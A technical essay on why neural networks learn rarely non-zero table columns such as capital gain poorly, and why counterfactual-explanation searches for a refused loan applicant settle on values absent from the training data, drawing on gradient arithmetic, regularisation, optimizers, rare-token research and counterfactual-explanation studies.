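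*FlowXpert* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, goes further, with a theorem that sparse inputs keep the gradient small and slow down training. It argues that this effect spreads through all the layers until the gradient disappears. The first claim follows from the chain rule, but the second requires the inputs of every later layer to be sparse too. That isn't guaranteed, since a bias or one ordinary feature is enough to keep a unit active. When the capital-gain column is zero, one weight per first-layer unit gets no gradient, but the rest of the network can still learn.

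### What standardisation changes

Standardisation turns the zeros into −0.10 and the gains of 5,000 into 9.95. A row without a gain now changes the weight w, but only by −0.10 times as much as it changes the bias b. Because this ratio is the same in all 9,900 rows without a gain, they determine only b − 0.10w. A weight of 0 with a bias of −2.2 fits them as well as a weight of 5 with a bias of −1.7. The network can learn w separately from b only from the 100 applicants with a gain.

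The average gradient over the whole table becomes

√(p(1 − p)) · (average δ with a gain − average δ without one).

For p = 0.01 the factor in front is 0.0995, ten times as large as before. Each change in w also has more effect, because the two values in the column are now 10.05 apart instead of 1. The product of these two numbers is exactly 1 whatever p is, so under plain gradient descent the predicted difference between applicants with and without a gain grows as fast in a rare column as in a common one. The model that needed 20 passes through the data to reach 33% would now reach it in about 31 batches.

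Standardisation fixes the slow learning, but it adds no information about applicants with a gain. The network learns quickly from very few of them, only about 20 in 31 batches.

It also affects predictions for values that nobody in the records has. When the network corrects an error on a row without a gain, it changes the bias by −ηδ, where η is the learning rate, and the weight by 0.1005ηδ. For an applicant with a gain of 5,000, the two changes cancel, because 0.1005 × 9.95 = 1. At 50,000, which is 100.4 on the standardised scale, the unit's sum moves by about 9.1ηδ, nine times as far as for the row that caused the correction, and in the opposite direction. Most of these movements average out once the network fits the bulk of the data, but every correction for an applicant without a gain still shifts the prediction for the refused applicant's counterfactual, and only the rows at 5,000 limit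 that shift.

### A penalty that scales with nothing

Engineers commonly add a penalty on large weights to the loss, to discourage the network from fitting noise. L2 regularisation, the usual kind, adds (λ/2)w² for each weight, where λ sets the strength. At the minimum, the derivative of the average loss and the derivative of the penalty have to cancel:

E[∂loss/∂w] + λw = 0.

If the column still contains true zeros, the rows with x = 0 contribute nothing to the first term, which therefore equals p·E[∂loss/∂w | x ≠ 0]. Rearranging gives

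λw = −p·E[∂loss/∂w | x ≠ 0].

The data's effect on the weight w is proportional to p, the share of training rows that have the value, while the penalty pulls w towards zero regardless of p. As the value becomes rarer, w therefore ends up closer to zero, even if the evidence in each row is just as strong. If no row has the value, the penalty shrinks w to zero, or w keeps its random starting value if there is no penalty.

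For the one-layer model with min–max scaling and a bias of −2.2, the balance becomes λw = p(0.69 − q), where q is the predicted probability of approval for someone with a gain. Solving this equation gives the values below. The correct probability is 69% in every row.

| λ | Prediction if 1% of rows have a gain | Prediction if 50% of rows have a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 66% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 48% | 68% |
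| 0.01 | 16% | 63% |

A penalty of λ = 0.01 moderately weakens the learned effect of a common feature and nearly eliminates that of a rare one. Someone who tuned λ on overall accuracy might well not notice, because the error affects only one applicant in a hundred.

Standardisation mostly removes this problem as well. With λ = 0.01, standardising the column raises the prediction from 16% to 66%. A linear regression with one feature and an unpenalised bias shows why. In that model, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by V/(V + λ), where V is the variance of the column. Under min–max scaling, V is p(1 − p), where p is the share of non-zero rows. A penalty of 0.01 therefore removes half of the coefficient when 1% of rows are non-zero, and 99% of it when only one row in 10,000 is. Standardisation sets V to 1 for every column, so the same penalty removes 1% in both cases.

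Standardising a column therefore avoids the shrinkage, regardless of how much evidence supports the coefficient. The penalty shrinks a coefficient based on one applicant no more than one based on 5,000, even though the coefficient based on one applicant is likely to be wrong.

### When a few rows agree by chance

Suppose only five of the 10,000 applicants had a capital gain, and that gains have no bearing on approval. Since 90% of applicants have the unfavourable label, the probability that all five share a label is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. So having a capital gain will, more likely than not, perfectly predict the label in these records by coincidence.

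If all five examples with the rare value have the unfavourable label, a logistic regression (a classifier whose logit is a single weighted sum of the features) has no finite best weight w for that value. In the column with true zeros, the five examples' part of the loss is 5·log(1 + e^(b + w)), which falls whenever w falls and approaches zero only as w goes to minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. The simplest example in *Bring More Data!*, a paper on logistic regression in medical research, is a table of two groups by two outcomes with one empty cell.

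According to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that the best estimate has an infinite component if and only if the data are separated. They called the separation complete if some weighted sum of the features puts every row with one label strictly on one side of a line and every other row strictly on the other, and quasi-complete if some rows lie exactly on the line. The five applicants are a quasi-complete case because the capital-gain column predicts their labels perfectly, while the other 9,995 applicants all have the same value in that column and include both labels.

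According to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, the two main causes are strong effects and scarce information, for instance when one value of a yes/no feature is rare. This can happen even in a large table. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found infinite estimates in a closely related kind of regression on about 5.5 million rows with 37 features.

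Software will still report a number. The algorithm stops when its steps become small, so the reported value depends on the program's stopping rule, as *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* points out. Something similar happens in a neural network trained without a penalty if it can fit the five rows through their capital gains. The weight keeps growing during training, though more and more slowly, so the number of training steps, rather than the lender's records, determines how strongly the model reacts to a gain.

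When five rows agree by accident, they nearly always share the common, unfavourable label; the probability that all five have the favourable one is one in 100,000. The weight then goes towards minus infinity, which makes gains look harmful, so a search for an approval would leave the column unchanged. The refused applicant is at risk mainly in two other cases. In the first, gains really do improve the chance of approval, and the lender happened to approve all of the few people who had one. In the second, very few rows have the value. A single row has the favourable label 10% of the time, so if a table has 50 columns that are each non-zero for one unrelated applicant, about five of them will have weights that grow without limit towards approval, and any one of these is enough for a search to exploit.

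The chance that the rows for the lender's actual 100 applicants all agree by accident is about 0.003%. But a network can combine features, and a later unit may respond to gains only among applicants under 30 with low incomes. If there are five such applicants, the chance of accidental agreement is again 59%.

Firth proposed a remedy for logistic regression in 1993. It adds ½·log|I(β)| to the log-likelihood (the quantity that training maximises), where I(β) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients β. As a coefficient goes to infinity, the predictions for the affected rows approach 0% or 100%, the information in those rows vanishes, and the added term falls without limit, so the maximum is always at a finite value.

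With a single yes/no feature, the correction amounts to adding half an approval and half a refusal to each group. A group with five refusals out of five then has a predicted approval rate of 0.5/6, or 8.3%, close to the 10% among everyone else, and the coefficient is about −0.2 instead of minus infinity. Five approvals out of five give 92%, and a single approved applicant gives 75%. The correction is far from a complete fix, because that single row would still make capital gain the most valuable thing an applicant could change. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* also warns that Firth's method can produce implausible estimates and does not minimise their mean squared error. The method is also meant for regression models. A neural network has so many interchangeable weights that its information matrix is huge and usually has a determinant of zero, so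 engineers use L2 penalties and early stopping instead.

### Training algorithms that take larger steps for rare features

Few engineers train networks with plain gradient descent. The most popular alternatives adapt the step size for each weight, and researchers invented them partly to help with rare features. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) introduced the method now known as AdaGrad in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*. They compare its purpose to finding needles in haystacks, where the needles are "very predictive but rarely seen features".

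AdaGrad divides each gradient by the root of the sum of all squared gradients that this weight has had so far:

w ← w − α·g / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g²),

where g is the current gradient and α the learning rate. The first non-zero gradient moves the weight by exactly α, whether the gradient was large or tiny. If all the gradients are the same size, the hundredth moves it by α/10 and the ten-thousandth by α/100. A feature that has appeared only a few times therefore gets much larger steps than one that appears in every row.

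Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) has become a standard optimizer for neural networks. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). At each step it moves the weight by α·m/√v, where α is the learning rate, after a correction that matters only early in training. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. With the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, m covers roughly the last ten steps and v the last thousand.

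Kingma and Ba single out the most extreme case of sparsity, in which a weight has had a gradient of zero at every step until now. Both averages are then zero, and a new gradient g makes them m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². The size of g cancels in the ratio, and the step has a length of

α·(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) = α·0.1/0.0316 ≈ 3.2α.

For weights with regular gradients, the step is at most about α. After the 3.2α step, the weight keeps moving in the same direction while the average m fades, even if every later gradient is zero. Together, these steps add up to about 32α, so one row can move the weight by about 32 times the learning rate before any other row counteracts it.

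The lender's 100 applicants with a gain are too many to produce this extreme, because nearly half of all batches contain one and the gradients are never zero for long. A value that occurs once in a table of 100,000 rows does produce it. With batches of 64, that row comes up about once every 1,560 steps. By then v has mostly decayed, and each appearance moves the weight by about 28α in total. This also requires the other rows to stay at exactly zero. In a standardised column they become −0.10, and their small gradients keep v from falling quite as low.

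Adam also changes the effect of an L2 penalty. If engineers add the penalty to the loss, the gradient of a weight is λw when the data contribute nothing to it. Adam divides by √v, which cancels λ, so it moves the weight towards zero by close to α per step, even when λ is tiny. A weight on a rare value could therefore change sharply when a row with that value appears, then drift back towards zero during the long gaps between such rows. Many software libraries avoid this by shrinking the weights in a separate operation.

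Kingma and Ba found evidence that adaptive steps help when they trained logistic regressions to classify film reviews. Each review was a row of 10,000 numbers, one for each of the most frequent words, and nearly all of them were zero. AdaGrad reduced the training loss much faster than gradient descent with momentum, and Adam was about as fast as AdaGrad. But their chart shows the loss on the training reviews, which a model can reduce by memorising coincidences about rare words just as well as by learning what the words mean. So the result is good evidence that adaptive steps speed up training, but we can't infer much from it about whether the weights were right.

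### Patterns planted in a handful of images

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) measured how few training examples a network needs to learn a false rule. They used three standard sets of small images (handwritten digits, items of clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. To plant this rule, they chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to some of its training images. The pattern was either a small mark or random noise spread across the whole image. They varied the number of altered images from 1 to 5,000 (1,000 for the photographs) and trained five networks with different random seeds in each setting.

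They then added the same pattern to the test images and computed a spurious score, the fraction of these images for which the pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 10 percentage points. A network that ignores the pattern scores about zero.

With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of altered images went from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some settings, one image out of 60,000 was enough. Weaker and smaller patterns needed more examples. Across the seven patterns, the average score correlated closely with how much the pattern changed an image, with correlations of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets.

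The link with size is worrying for tabular data because, measured by size, a rare value in a standardised column is a very strong pattern. A row of 14 ordinary standardised features has a typical length of about 3.7, the square root of 14. A single capital gain of 5,000 contributes 9.95, more than all the other features together.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed with the number of planted examples. On the digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%. Adding the pattern to images of other classes lowered accuracy somewhat even in networks that had never seen the pattern, especially for the strong noise. Accuracy on these images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 planted examples, and only this additional fall counts as evidence of a learned rule.

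Yang and colleagues also ran a more natural version with photographs of objects in different settings. They removed one setting, such as autumn scenes, from the training data and then put back a few examples that all showed the same kind of object. Ten of these examples significantly affected the network in five of nine trials, a much weaker effect than in the planted experiments. The networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs, which must have included plenty of autumn scenes, so the setting was less new to them than a noise pattern.

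The type of network made some difference. Only fully connected networks, the kind usually applied to tables, learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 examples. Networks designed for images needed more or didn't learn it at all. Networks trained with Adam were slightly more likely to learn the false rule than those trained with plain gradient descent, which fits how Adam calculates its steps, but the choice of algorithm didn't determine the outcome.

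To explain the abruptness, Yang and colleagues analyse a linear regression on two classes. The pattern's influence jumps almost as soon as its share of the rows rises above zero, and the jump is sharper when the pattern is strong relative to the random variation in the same direction. A zero-inflated column is close to the worst case, because the 9,900 applicants without a gain all have the same value, with no random variation to obscure the few who differ.

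The same analysis led to two remedies, weight decay (an L2 penalty) and adding random noise to the inputs during training. With well-chosen settings, each lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In a linear regression, noise with variance σ² has the same effect as adding σ² to the penalty λ, so the surviving share of a coefficient falls from V/(V + λ) to V/(V + λ + σ²). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would halve the effect of capital gain under min–max scaling, where V is 0.0099, but would remove only about 1% of it in a standardised column. Engineers who copy a setting from one table to another may therefore get no protection, and those who increase the noise or the penalty until it works will also weaken any true effect of the rare value.

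Other remedies failed. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, lowered the score only by lowering accuracy too. Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the altered images' influence from trained networks, either by continuing the training for 70 passes without them or by estimating their influence and subtracting it. The scores stayed about as high as before. One possible reason, based on the gradient rule, is that few of the remaining images contain anything like the pattern, so no gradient moves the weights back. A lender that discovered a mistake in a few records with large capital gains would probably have to retrain its network from scratch. Even the two methods that helped did not remove the false rule completely.

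Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on images and say that their findings may not carry over to other tasks. Their planted examples also all had the same label by design, whereas the lender approved 69 of its 100 applicants with a gain and refused 31. The experiments are strong evidence that a network can learn a rule from one to three examples, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in a table where nobody planted anything.

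### Rarely seen tokens in language models

In language models, a rare token corresponds to an input column that is almost always zero. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model has a separate set of weights, called an embedding, for each token. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to having one input column per token, with a 1 where the token occurs and a 0 everywhere else. If a token never occurs in training, its column contains only zeros.

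Some tokens in a model's vocabulary rarely or never appear in its training text, because companies often build the tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and of later models that reused its tokenizer. Tokens like this can cause a model to produce garbled or invented text.

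Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for them systematically. They started from the gradient argument: if a model has separate embeddings for input and output, the input embedding of an absent token changes only through weight decay. It shrinks towards zero if the engineers apply weight decay to it, and otherwise stays at its starting value, which is usually small. These are the two outcomes that the balance λw = −p·E[∂loss/∂w | x ≠ 0] gives for p = 0. Unusually short input embeddings should therefore reveal tokens that the model has hardly seen. (If a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, every training step changes all of them, and Land and Bartolo used a different measure.)

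They checked this on OLMo, a language model whose training data are public. Their measures correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, across the entire range of frequencies and not just for the rarest tokens. They then gave each model prompts that would make it repeat an ordinary token with high probability, and counted a suspect token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

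GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, which GPT-NeoX's developers built on the same data they used to train their model. GPT-NeoX had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 suspected tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on different data, had 178 confirmed tokens. The models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this gap if the problem comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data.

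Rare tokens provide good evidence that networks hardly learn the weights for rare feature values, and they do so at a far larger scale than any experiment with tabular data. They are not evidence about how networks extrapolate to larger numbers, because a token is either present or absent, whereas a capital gain can be far larger than any in the training data.

### What is known about tables

There is little research on table columns that are mostly zeros. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) comes fairly close, though it concerns the number of zeros in a row rather than how few non-zero values a column has. Engineers often fill missing entries with zeros, and the paper finds that a network's output then varies widely with the number of missing entries in a row. To correct this, it proposes dividing each row by its number of non-zero entries. This matters to a lender whose form lets people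 leave the capital-gain field blank, because a zero could then mean either "no gain" or "no answer".

Other work uses similar terms but is less closely related. In *Predicting property damage from tornadoes with zero-inflated neural networks* (2018), the quantity with many zeros is the damage that the networks predict, not one of their inputs. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) shows that sparse inputs change how quickly error falls as models and datasets grow, but its theory covers a simplified kind of model that doesn't learn its own features. It leaves open whether networks that do learn their own features would concentrate on rare but informative inputs or generalise less well.

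None of these studies directly tests how a neural network learns a zero-inflated column in a table. This would be easy to test by generating tables in which a capital gain has a known effect on approval, lowering the share of applicants who have one from 50% down to 0.01%, and comparing the learned effect with the true one under different scalings, penalties and training algorithms. For now, the case that networks learn these columns badly rests on the arithmetic of gradients and on evidence from images and text. The arithmetic is exact for simple models, but it can't predict whether a particular lender's network will react too weakly to a capital gain or far too strongly.

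## Why does the search for a counterfactual settle on unsupported values?

A search for a counterfactual usually changes the feature that raises the logit most for a given distance. If the lender's network reacts too strongly to capital gains, a small change in that column raises the logit a lot, so the search puts a capital gain in the applicant's explanation. The search skips the column if the network reacts too weakly to it. Searches therefore turn up a model's exaggerated weights more often than its understated ones.

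### Logit per unit of distance

Wachter and colleagues' formula, λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), adds an output penalty to a distance penalty. For the refused applicant, f is the predicted probability of approval and y′ is 1. Suppose the distance adds up the changes in all the features, multiplying the change in feature j by a price w_j, and let β_j be the slope of the logit along that feature. Raising the feature slightly lowers the output penalty by 2λf(1 − f)²β_j per unit and raises the distance penalty by w_j. The feature therefore starts to move only when

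2λf(1 − f)²·β_j > w_j.

Since λ and f are the same for every feature, the first feature to change as λ rises is the one with the largest β_j/w_j, the logit gained per unit of distance.

Suppose the lender's network uses min–max scaling, which maps a capital gain of 0 to 0 and a gain of 5,000 to 1. The applicant's logit is −2.2 without a gain and 3.0 higher with a gain of 5,000. Suppose also that incomes in the records span 200,000 and that every 10,000 of extra income adds 0.4 to the logit, or 8 over the whole span. If the distance function weighs capital gain by 1 and income by 20, a unit of distance raises the logit by 3.0 through the gain and by 0.4 through income. The search starts to change the gain when λ passes 2.1, but it would not change income until λ passed 15.

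The factor f(1 − f)² grows as the probability climbs from 10% to 33%, and it doesn't return to its starting level until about 65%. So once the gain starts to increase, it continues to about 4,700, while the applicant's income doesn't change. A gain of about 3,700 would have been enough for approval. No applicant in the records has a gain of either amount.

The network refuses her at a gain of zero and approves her at 5,000, so its decision must change somewhere in this gap. A search for the smallest change stops near that point, and would do so even if the network had learned the effect of a 5,000 gain perfectly.

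The slope has to be much shallower for the search to arrive at 50,000, as in the original example. Suppose the lender had approved only 12 of the 100 applicants with a gain, and the network had learned a coefficient of 0.022 on the standardised gain z. Suppose also that the search may change only the gain, because nobody can lower their age or raise their salary at will. The logit, −2.2 + 0.022z, then reaches zero at z = 100, a gain of about 50,000.

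The position of this counterfactual is 2.2 divided by the slope, so a small error in a shallow slope moves it a long way. A slope estimated from 100 such applicants has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the slope itself. With a slope of 0.08 the counterfactual would be near 14,000, and with 0.011 it would be near 100,000. With a slope of zero there would be no counterfactual. With a negative slope, the search would move below zero unless something stopped it, and would return a negative capital gain, which is below the training range. Laugel and colleagues mention a similarly absurd explanation, that a customer would get credit by earning a negative amount of money.

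If age had the same slope, the search would return an age above 1,200, which anyone would reject. But a capital gain of 50,000 is believable, and the applicant can't tell from the figure that the lender has no records of such a gain.

Comparing many columns makes the problem worse, because some rare columns will be associated with approval by coincidence. If each of 50 irrelevant yes/no columns has a "yes" for five unrelated applicants, there is a 35% probability that in at least one column, three or more of the five have the favourable label. A network that fits those rows closely will then approve an average applicant when that column changes to "yes", and a search that compares all 50 columns will find it. If each column had a "yes" for 5,000 applicants, most of them couldn't have the favourable label, because only 1,000 applicants have it.

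### When the usual yardstick is zero

The weight given to changes in each feature determines which features the search changes most readily. Someone has to set these weights, because a year of age and a unit of income have no natural common scale. A common choice is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a tutorial for the software library, prefers the MAD to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less.

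This strength becomes a defect for zero-inflated features. If more than half of a feature's values are zero, the median is zero and more than half of the distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero. This is the case for the capital-gain and capital-loss columns in the Adult data. Every nonzero capital gain then counts as an outlier, and dividing by the MAD is impossible.

According to its documentation, DiCE replaces a MAD of zero with "a practical value", but the number isn't given. When users supply only each feature's range instead of full records, DiCE sets every MAD to 1 by default, so 1 is a plausible substitute here too. The effect of using 1 depends on the feature's units. The table below compares four ways of measuring distance for the same network and applicant, assuming incomes roughly follow a bell curve with a MAD of 10,000.

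| How the search measures a change | Cost of a gain of 5,000 | Logit per unit of distance, capital gain | Logit per unit of distance, income | Feature the search changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD, no substitute for zero | infinite | 0 | 0.4 | income |
| MAD in raw units, zero replaced by 1 | 5,000 | 0.0006 | 0.4 | income |
| MAD on a 0–1 scale, zero replaced by 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | capital gain |
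| Standard deviations | 10.05 | 0.30 | 0.59 | income |

In raw units, the search penalizes a gain of 5,000 as heavily as 5,000 separate income rises of 10,000 each, so it leaves the column unchanged. On the 0–1 scale, it penalizes the same gain only as heavily as one such rise. The applicant would receive an entirely different explanation because of a preprocessing step, although the model's decision rule is the same in all four rows.

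DiCE's gradient search for PyTorch models scales features to between 0 and 1 before computing their MADs, as in the third row. Its genetic search, which tries out and recombines candidate rows, computes the MADs from the raw columns. That would give income a weight of 1/10,000 and capital gain a weight of 1, so the genetic search would probably avoid changing capital gain. If both searches use 1 as the substitute, they could explain the same refusal with different features.

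In DiCE's version of the Adult data, the inverse-MAD weights penalize a change in age about seven times as heavily as a change in a categorical feature such as occupation, and a change in weekly working hours about three times as heavily as a change in age. In the tutorial, the developers set both weights to 1 and asked for four counterfactuals for a 22-year-old woman who worked 45 hours a week. In most of them, age and hours went to the extremes of their ranges, 17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours. These values are inside the training range, but very few people have them, especially in combination with her other feature values.

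A zero-inflated column would get this weight of 1 by default. The demonstration is only suggestive, because it covers one person and one model. DiCE also rewards counterfactuals for differing from one another, which may have helped push them to the extremes. The demonstration can't show the problem with capital gains directly, because the version of the Adult dataset in DiCE's tutorials has only age and working hours as numerical features.

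The distance penalty in DiCE's gradient search is also weak. By default, the code multiplies it by 0.5 and divides it by the number of columns. With 14 columns, moving from no gain to a gain of 5,000 adds about 0.04 to the distance penalty and reduces the output penalty by 3.0. The default output penalty reaches zero only at a logit of 1, or a 73% chance of approval, so the search can still reduce it after crossing the decision boundary. The change that reaches that logit with the smallest distance penalty is a gain of 5,000 plus an extra income of 5,000. The gain stops at 5,000 only because the code keeps every feature within its permitted range, which by default is the range in the training data.

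A single record with an unusually large gain could remove that protection, because each gain is scaled by the largest in the column. If one applicant had a gain of 50,000, a gain of 5,000 would fall from 1 to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, and the search's penalty for it would fall to a tenth of what it was. If the slope per unit of money stayed the same, the search would then reach a logit of 1 at a gain of about 5,300, which no applicant has.

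The search can even start at unsupported values. When a user asks for four counterfactuals, DiCE by default starts the first at the applicant's own values and adds a further 0.01 to every changeable feature for each of the other three. On the lender's scale, those three start with capital gains of 50, 100 and 150. Another setting draws each starting value uniformly from the feature's range, so nearly every starting capital gain falls between 0 and 5,000, where the lender has no records.

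These choices also affect measures of feature importance. DiCE can rank features by importance, measured by how often they change across a set of counterfactuals. A feature that the search can change with little penalty will therefore rank higher, even if its effect on the model is modest.

Changing the formula for distance doesn't reliably help. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) describes methods that measure distance in several ways. Growing Spheres looks for the row at the shortest straight-line distance, which spreads the change over all the features that matter. For the refused applicant, with both features standardised, the result would be an income about 44,000 higher and a capital gain of about 740, another amount that nobody has. LORE looks for the row with the fewest changed features, whatever the size of the changes, so a capital gain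 of 50,000 counts as no farther away than one of 5,000.

### Measuring how often counterfactuals lack a connection to the data

Laugel and colleagues tested how often a classifier's counterfactuals lack support from any training row. They apply the test from their iris experiment and call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly labelled training row of the new class and the predicted label never changes along that path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region that the classifier assigns to the new class but that contains none of that class's correctly labelled training rows.

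Since nobody can check every point on a path, they accept a chain of points instead, each less than a small distance ε from the next and all with the same predicted label. To test a row x, they proceed as follows:

1. They find the closest correctly labelled training row of the other class and take the ball around x that just reaches it.
2. They sample many points evenly from this ball and keep those that the classifier assigns to the other class.
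3. They group the points that chains connect. Every point in the same group as the training row is justified.
4. For the other groups, they move outwards in shells to the next closest training rows, until each group either connects to one or stops growing. Points in groups that never connect are unjustified.

They set ε to the largest gap between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. In each test, they record whether x has any unjustified counterfactuals nearby and what share of the nearby counterfactuals are unjustified.

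The experiment used four datasets: iris flowers, half-moons (artificial points arranged in two crescents), Boston house prices, and ProPublica's records on criminal reoffending. For each, the researchers trained a random forest, a set of 200 decision trees that vote, on 70% of the rows and tested the remaining rows. For Boston they also trained a support vector machine. In a second experiment, they ran Growing Spheres, LORE and HCLS only on high-risk rows, those for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. HCLS looks for the highest probability of the new class within a maximum distance.

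| Data and classifier | Rows with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified | Unjustified results for high-risk rows: HCLS / Growing Spheres / LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 37% / 37% / 30% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 17% / 33% / 17% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 14% / 16% / 0% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 5% / 7% / 0% |
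| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 6% / 6% / 2% |

Unjustified counterfactuals are common near real rows, and Laugel and colleagues conclude that existing search methods are vulnerable to them. Their conclusion is fair, because none of the three methods can recognise a pocket. But the last column is weak evidence that searches end in pockets disproportionately often. For a high-risk row, picking one of the sampled counterfactuals at random would give an unjustified one at least 25% of the time. On the Boston and reoffending data, all three methods returned unjustified counterfactuals considerably less often than that.

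They did worse only on iris and, for Growing Spheres, on half-moons. The published iris results include both an average risk of 0.05% and rows with a risk of 25% or more. Both can't be true of such a small dataset, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

The share of affected rows depends heavily on the type of classifier. On the Boston data, replacing the forest with a support vector machine cut it from 63% to 29%. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because a straight boundary leaves no pockets. Laugel and colleagues tested no neural networks, and they designed the procedure for tables with few features. Their percentages therefore show that the problem exists, but can't be applied to the lender's network.

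More importantly, the refused applicant's counterfactual of 50,000 would pass this test. In the network whose logit keeps rising with the gain and reaches 27.8 at 50,000, an unbroken path of approvals connects the counterfactual to an applicant whom the lender approved with a gain of 5,000. The network still approves that applicant as the gain rises to 50,000. It also continues to approve as the age, income and other features change to match the refused applicant's, because the gain outweighs all of them. The counterfactual is therefore justified, although no record lies near it. The definition catches isolated pockets but misses extrapolation, which is the more likely fault in a ReLU network.

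The companion paper on the iris flowers includes a measure that would detect the distance. Laugel and colleagues find the closest correctly labelled training row of the new class, then divide the distance between the counterfactual and that row by the distance between that row and its nearest neighbour in the class. A score near 1 means the counterfactual is about as close to the data as the data are to one another. For one flower, Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and HCLS scored 12.98. Across the test set, 86.7% of the counterfactuals from HCLS scored between 0 and 3, but others reached about 14.

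A capital gain of 50,000 is at least 90 standard deviations from the closest approved applicant. If that applicant's own nearest approved neighbour is 3 standard deviations away, the score is at least 30.

These results point to a conflict between making the smallest change and seeking high confidence. The smallest change can land in a nearby pocket, and Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS avoids some pockets because it goes further from the original row. But going further to gain confidence is risky with a ReLU network, whose confidence usually keeps growing with distance, so a method like HCLS would tend to go as far as its maximum distance allows.

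### The same calculation as an attack

People who want to fool a classifier solve nearly the same problem as people who want to explain it. An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but that a model misclassifies, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that both can come from minimising

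d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y_des),

where y_des is the desired output and d′ measures how far the model's output is from it. Wachter and colleagues' formula is the case in which d′ is a squared difference.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought it often describes an impossible case and relies on an unsuitable distance measure. Browne and Swift, whose view Freiesleben also discusses, consider the two mathematically identical and think they differ only in whether people can make sense of the features.

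Freiesleben uses a thought experiment to argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different. A classifier that labeled every input correctly wherever a correct label exists would still have counterfactuals, because one could ask which similar-looking digit it would read as a 9 instead of a 3. It would have no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified. A counterfactual may or may not be misclassified, and this is the main difference between the two.

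He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with another label, whereas an attack still works if it is a little further away. An explanation that isn't the closest one can include changes that had no effect on the decision. He gives the example of a loan explanation that changes the applicant's gender along with something else. The model ignores gender, but the applicant would reasonably conclude that it mattered.

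This argument seems right as a matter of definition, and it clarifies what is unknown about the refused applicant. If the lender's own staff would approve someone like her with a capital gain of 50,000, the counterfactual is correct. If they would refuse her, it meets the misclassification condition for an adversarial example. If her form also states that she sold no assets, the row may have no correct label, which Freiesleben allows for with unrealistic inputs. The search can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses only the model's output.

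Freiesleben expects adversarial examples to be rarer in tabular data than in images. For images, the space of possible inputs is so much larger than the training data that a search for a nearby input with another label will probably find one that the model handles unreliably. He argues that in tabular data, models extrapolate better, the features depend on one another in simpler ways, and distance measures that favour changing few features often leave those dependencies intact.

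This reasoning doesn't fit zero-inflated columns well. Changing only the capital gain breaks the link between the gain and the question about sold assets. He also gives no measurements for the claim about extrapolation. In the experiment with hospital records, most models' confidence rose as a single column became more extreme, which suggests that the claim doesn't hold for extreme values.

The explanations proposed for adversarial examples also vary in how well they fit the lender's network. As Freiesleben recounts, Szegedy and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to regions where data are improbable, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the linearity of many models. Both accounts fit the network, which continues in a straight line where it has no records. Ilyas and colleagues instead traced adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but that people don't use.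 This account would fit if capital gains do help applicants and the network has learned this correctly up to 5,000. The network's only error would then be extending a real pattern too far.

The overlap also means that applicants could use some explanations to deceive a lender. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. An applicant who is told that a capital gain of 50,000 would change the decision could likewise declare a false one if the lender doesn't verify gains.

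## Does resampling the training data help?

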